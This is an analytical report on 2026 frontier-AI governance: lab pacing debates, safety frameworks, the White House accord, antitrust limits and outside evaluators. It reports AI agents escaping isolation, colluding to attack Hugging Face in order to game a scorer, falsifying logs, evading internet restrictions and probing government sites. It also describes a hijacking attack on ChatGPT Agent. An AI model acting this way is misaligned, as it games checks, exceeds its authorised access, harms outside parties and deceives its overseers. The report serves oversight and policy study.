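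Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct", a response The Tribune printed in full in *Direction is correct*, but he did not promise to admit evaluators. He preferred a July plan for an American standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. Labs would hand over their frontier models up to 30 days before launch for tests of hacking, biological risk and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it judged one necessary. Hassabis wanted the examiners outside the lab, whereas Amodei's evaluators would work inside it under a contract with the lab.

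Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected calls for an industry slowdown. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safety and could act on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his commercial argument that a careless lab will lose business, because users will avoid agents that do not follow their intentions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. These incentives work for faults that customers can notice, but much less well for a small chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody.

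### The case against slowing down

Some people in the industry think the danger is overstated or that engineers can handle it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called safety an engineering matter. He argued that people can control AI systems because they build them, which leaves less need for new rules or a slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that Anthropic's critics were unconvinced by its claim that AI might soon design its own successors.

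The sceptics have a fair point about the evidence. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The frightening part is an extrapolation that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities might take over much of the internet. The median AI researcher in the surveys that Gan cited also thought a catastrophe unlikely. But Huang's reply also has a gap, because engineers at OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did not control them.

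Forecasts that give a date can also weaken belief in the danger. If the date passes without a disaster, many people will conclude that the warning was false, even if precautions prevented it.

Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies that already lead. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has long made this case. In a 2023 essay, its co-founder Marc Andreessen compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who sincerely supported Prohibition, and companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers who got rich from the alcohol ban.

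Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, applied similar reasoning to the request for a waiver on 15 September. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said companies that ask for many regulations and an antitrust exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, agreed. Antitrust experts added that existing law allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks.

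Amodei's own essay gives this objection some support. He promises that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a limit that preserves every company's position benefits whichever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf nevertheless agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and concluded that someone outside the industry should regulate it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, likewise called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

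So the objection helps settle who should not write the rules, but it is little help in judging the size of the danger, because a warning can be both profitable and true. Ferguson and Amodei start from much the same facts. In August, Ferguson had cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone worried about safety could cite the same releases as evidence of a race.

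The objection to a slowdown with the most political weight is that China would gain an advantage. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Amodei accepts the premise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the conditions: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

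AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies work from would be less capable. This argument is plausible for labs that copy American models but weaker for labs that can advance on their own.

The conditions that reassure American officials also alienate Chinese officials. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. American and Chinese officials could both believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether a proposal to slow down is sincere.

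### What the public believes

Americans are more united than the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and most of the rest said the speed was about right. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

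About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that much importance, which challenges politicians who assume that voters put the race first. But people could rate every aim as important without choosing between them, so the poll does not show how much economic growth or national advantage they would give up for safety. "Too fast" also covers several worries. A truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times was thinking mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks.

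This concern also does not yet clearly favor either party. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly between the two. A politician who ignores the majority's concern may therefore lose few votes.

### Belief without enforcement

A shared belief defines what counts as a breach, and Zuckerberg's refusal to join a slowdown is a good test of what that definition now covers. In refusing, he pointed to Meta's own safety delay, endorsed independent evaluators as "industry best practice" and said that Meta devotes most of its compute to serving people. He justified himself as if he accepted that a lab must make its own models safe and let outsiders examine them, so that norm seems to have some force even at Meta. The norm that labs should slow down together has much less force because he rejected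 it openly, which by Krasner's reasoning about diplomats does more harm than quiet cheating.

It is impossible to tell from belief alone whether anyone follows the norm. Outsiders cannot tell from a post whether Meta delayed Muse because it was unsafe or because it was unfinished, and only a delay for safety would count as following a regime. The claim about compute is just as hard to check without access to the company's records.

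Meta's refusal did it no obvious harm either. In October it released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg said they had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported that the Muse assistant had already topped Apple's download chart, that independent testers praised the new models, and that investors expected Muse to bring in revenue.

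Shared beliefs about danger do impose one mild penalty on companies with weaker safety practices, through their reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression. The method also depends on practices that job candidates can see, so it does little against secret breaches.

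Forlini compares a joint slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could prevent any slowdown. That claim is probably too strong, since restraint by a single lab still lowered the risk in Gan's model. The harder problem is keeping the other labs slow while Meta gains on them. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

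## What laboratories bind themselves to and when they keep to it

In a safety framework, a lab announces in advance which dangerous capabilities will make it add safeguards or stop work. Frameworks are meant to settle this before a launch date depends on it, because a lab that waits until it has built a dangerous model will be under pressure to take few precautions. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In 2026 the labs had to apply these rules to models that worried them.

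### One rule taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create an unprecedented one. A model crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2026.

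A model crosses the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. It also crosses the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance as warning signs. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide abilities that an attacker might still extract. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, then uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, though it is not bound by the scores. It can also ask for slower tests, such as attacks by human experts.

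A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might be able to escape from the lab's own. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has to agree. OpenAI can also rewrite its safety framework, and in the 2025 version it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics.

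Much depends on the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI mostly does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because two honest committees could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule. The halt has a similar weakness, since OpenAI can end it by writing the missing standard.

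OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### How Anthropic's and Google's frameworks differ

Two thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, concern chemical and biological weapons. The others concern AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and AI that automates research.

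Anthropic would cross the research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would now improve 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lasting threefold acceleration would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's. If both labs promised to stop at "automated research", they could therefore stop at quite different times.

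For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans next to stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to pursue its plans but not to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It describes the contents of its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Its firmest promises concern procedure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, let staff report breaches anonymously, and hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed these procedures.

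Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve. The board can change the policy itself after consulting the trust. The board has done so often, and version 3.4 was the fifth of 2026.

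Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February and September 2025, has much the same structure. It sets "critical capability levels", uses tests to give early warning of them, and requires an internal body to accept a written safety argument before release. In the February version, Google warned that its adoption of these protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By 2026, all three companies had said publicly that they might do less if their rivals did less.

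### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier promise, in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was firmer. The company could release a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. It had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said these commitments applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 ended them when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

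Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one lab paused to build safeguards while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Gan's model partly supports this argument. One lab slowing down alone achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would have, but it still lowered the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause might leave the world less safe needs the further assumption that a careful lab does more good at the frontier than just behind it. That may be true, but a company at the frontier has an interest in believing it.

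Anthropic replaced the old pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

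Conditional promises can sustain cooperation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm paces as long as the other does. But Anthropic must delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack such evidence and so have no duty to delay. If every lab adopted these terms, each might wait for proof that the others were being cautious, and none would have to provide it first.

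Critics replied that the original policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did the same, it could have written that in 2023. The objection matters because employees, customers and governments had relied on the wording to judge how trustworthy the company was. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives rivals no commitment to rely on.

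The timing is also uncomfortable. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the existing threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. So Anthropic withdrew the pledge as its models approached a threshold. This does not prove that it wanted to escape the rule, but it does mean that the pledge was never tested by a situation that required Anthropic to pause.

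Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In October 2024 it reported small breaches of its own policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change and deserves credit for publishing its own breaches. But a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules can usually find a good reason to relax them.

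### What the labs paused in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped work several times that year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The Hugging Face attack led to a larger pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according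 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Anthropic paused some testing and training after Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. When Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August, most training had resumed, but some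 high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave this model as an example of one the company was holding back until it met its safety standards.

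| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Misbehaviour in internal use | Access to a model for long tasks | Not stated; limited access back by 20 July | OpenAI's account only |
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's account only |
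| OpenAI, August | Possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | Many tasks still paused on 18 August | Invited outsiders could test the model's abilities, which would not confirm the pause |
| Anthropic, July–August | Claude's access to outside systems | Hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Outside testers could see their own work stop, but not the training |
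| OpenAI, September | Agents that evaded restrictions or probed government sites | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's account and press reports |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed to stay within limits in internal tests | Public release | Still held back on 18 November | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale, but not why |

### Rules, incidents and outside pressure

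Incidents explain most of these pauses better than written rules do. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, High rather than Critical, so the halt rule did not apply to it in July. Anthropic's policy did not require its summer pauses either. The frameworks were designed around models' capabilities, but the incidents showed how models would behave when they had the chance. Tests of behaviour had missed this too, and Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

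Astra is the best example in favor of a written rule. OpenAI announced its conclusion within a day, explained it in the wording of its framework, and tightened security even though the model had not attacked anybody. Without a written threshold, the company might well have treated Astra's results as good news about a stronger product.

However, OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. It wrote stricter controls and continued the work that met them. This may comply with the framework if those controls count as the missing Critical standard, but OpenAI itself decided that they did. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

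OpenAI published some evidence for that judgment. In simulated hacking tests with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for the older model. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the refusal rate means little unless we know how many times an attacker can try.

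Both incidents and rules seem to have contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In response to an incident, OpenAI began after July to require a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, along with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. These requirements may then have stopped Astra. The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate out. By late September more than a thousand lab employees had signed the pacing letter, Amodei had published his essay, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed government sites, all of which gave the company good reason to be seen stopping.

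Some of these pauses also served the labs' ordinary interests. A company whose agents have broken into another business faces lawsuits and angry customers if it happens again, so it would probably stop to fix the fault even if no safety norm existed. By Krasner's standard, such pauses are weak evidence of a regime. They are still some evidence, because OpenAI accepted long delays to research and heavier monitoring without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it watched. But a lab that will stop alone for two weeks to repair its security may be unwilling to stop alone for a year if nobody knows how to make the next model safe.

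### Joint pledges, from Seoul to the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American labs and firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

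Twelve of the 20 signatories of the Seoul pledge had published a framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%. The criteria are demanding, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Even so, most of the companies that met the pledge did so with fairly thin documents, and the other eight seem to have faced few consequences for publishing nothing.

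An earlier set of American promises fared similarly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that made pledges to the Biden administration in 2023. The average company showed public evidence of keeping about half of what it had promised. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not describe in public, but a rival deciding whether to trust them could not have told that from the public evidence either.

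The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is shorter and has fewer members. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. A company that follows it sets up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and access to computer systems that nobody intended.
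2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new legal requirements or penalties, but a company that falsely claims in public to follow it could face action for deceiving consumers.

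*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already had several of these practices in place. It also notes that such controls do not always work, since OpenAI had some when its agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The outside audit and the board committee are probably the most useful parts of the accord, because they let bad news bypass the managers responsible for a launch. Their value depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see and publish.

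The 2026 accord omits the most important promise from Seoul, where the companies that signed in 2024 accepted that some risks should stop a model altogether. The six companies that signed in 2026 agreed to watch for risks and fix problems, but they named no level of danger at which they would halt and set no limit on speed, so the accord leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle is close to Zuckerberg's position, and it probably helps explain how he and Amodei could sign the same document seventeen days after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown.

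### What antitrust law allows

Even labs that wanted to limit their speed jointly would face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat the plainest violations, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the motive, and judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. A promise among rivals to train models more slowly looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Companies that break the law risk criminal fines, executives risk prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

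Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a defendant may show that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Labs that said racing was too dangerous to continue would be making a rather similar argument.

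A joint slowdown in research can also break the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. Unlike the carmakers, AI labs would be delaying a more dangerous product rather than a safer one. That difference would matter to a jury and probably to prosecutors, but it might not satisfy a court.

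Much useful cooperation is legal or carries little risk. Labs can publish safety research, warn one another about attacks, and agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, as long as each decides for itself what to build and when to release it. The White House Accord stays within these limits because its members discuss standards but do not agree on a pace. Each lab may also pause on its own. Offering to pause if other labs do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against a company that publicly invited its rival to stop competing on price, even though the rival never agreed.

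This helps explain why lawyers and lab leaders disagreed in September about whether an exemption was necessary. The antitrust experts who thought existing law was sufficient were probably right about shared tests and warnings. A common limit on the rate of progress goes further, and Congress could pass a law exempting it. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Either route would require officials to trust that the labs were not simply protecting their lead, which Ferguson clearly doubted.

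A speed limit set by law would avoid the problem, because labs that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei's November proposal took this form. A legal limit would also prevent the companies bound by it from deciding when to relax it.

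## How outside evaluators find out what a laboratory is doing

Outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of their 2026 pauses. A regime needs better evidence, because hidden progress can undo an agreement to pace development, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

To enforce a safety norm, outsiders need to know a model's capabilities before its release, how the lab uses its models internally, when something goes wrong, and whether the safeguards work. Internal use is the hardest to see because a lab may never sell some of the models it runs. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing a model before release is not enough, because it can be dangerous before the public gets it.

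Outsiders have six main ways to learn these things, and the lab controls most of them:

| Channel | Who grants access | Who pays | Who may publish | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The lab, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | The lab decides what to fix |
| Private evaluators before release | The lab | Mostly the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, sometimes only after the lab approves the text | The lab decides whether to release |
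| Embedded evaluators | The lab | Donors or the lab | The evaluator, after redactions; some need permission | The lab decides; in one OpenAI pilot a board committee gets the full report |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The lab | Usually the lab | The accord creates no duty to publish | A committee of the lab's board receives the report |
| Incident reports | Nobody needs to | The lab or the victim | The lab or the victim | Repairs, and sometimes pauses or lawsuits |
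| Whistleblowers | Nobody; employees already have access | The employee, who may lose a job | The employee, who may breach a duty of confidence | Depends on the press, regulators and courts |

### Tests before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

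OpenAI had good reason to welcome this finding, which helped it protect its customers. Its interests would be very different if a tester found a model too dangerous to sell.

Private evaluators work under similar conditions. OpenAI said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped to check early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary.

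METR also reviews the labs' own safety arguments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the company supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview key employees. Such a review can catch weak reasoning that testing the model would miss.

When outside evaluators find flaws, a laboratory may make repairs that no outsider can confirm. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received the full results of a summer test of its internal monitoring, while the public received a broad summary and the evaluators did not verify the fixes.

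### Incidents and employees

Tests give little information about what a lab's models do when they aren't being tested. Outsiders rely on incident reports for that, but a lab has much less reason to publish one if nobody else knows about the incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the public had probably heard about only a small share of the incidents.

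Employees can fill some of these gaps, but they take a personal risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

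### The Hugging Face case

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR had published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 26 June, but most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model, which a test before release would not normally cover.

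On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that on 8 July OpenAI had started testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, some of which received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

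The investigators could not have learned this by testing a finished model from outside. They read about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the much broader set on the last visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have had far weaker evidence.

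OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how far the security breach went or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The investigation also did not cover a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR's own standard for a thorough investigation also requires running the models involved, to see whether they misbehave again, and searching their training data. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

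The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some agents had altered other records without detection. The three investigators also had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and the investigators were not confident that they would have caught an agent lying.

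METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators could say whether important material was missing, and they stated that none was except what they had marked in the text.

They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that even candid evaluators feel pressure when their next investigation depends on a lab's permission.

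### Embedded evaluators by December

In September, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators are meant to see far more, because they can follow a model through training and talk to the people who decide how to use it.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, within a week. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not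 meet.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), comes closer to the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

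OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults, so Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December checking the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

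These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may suggest names but can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

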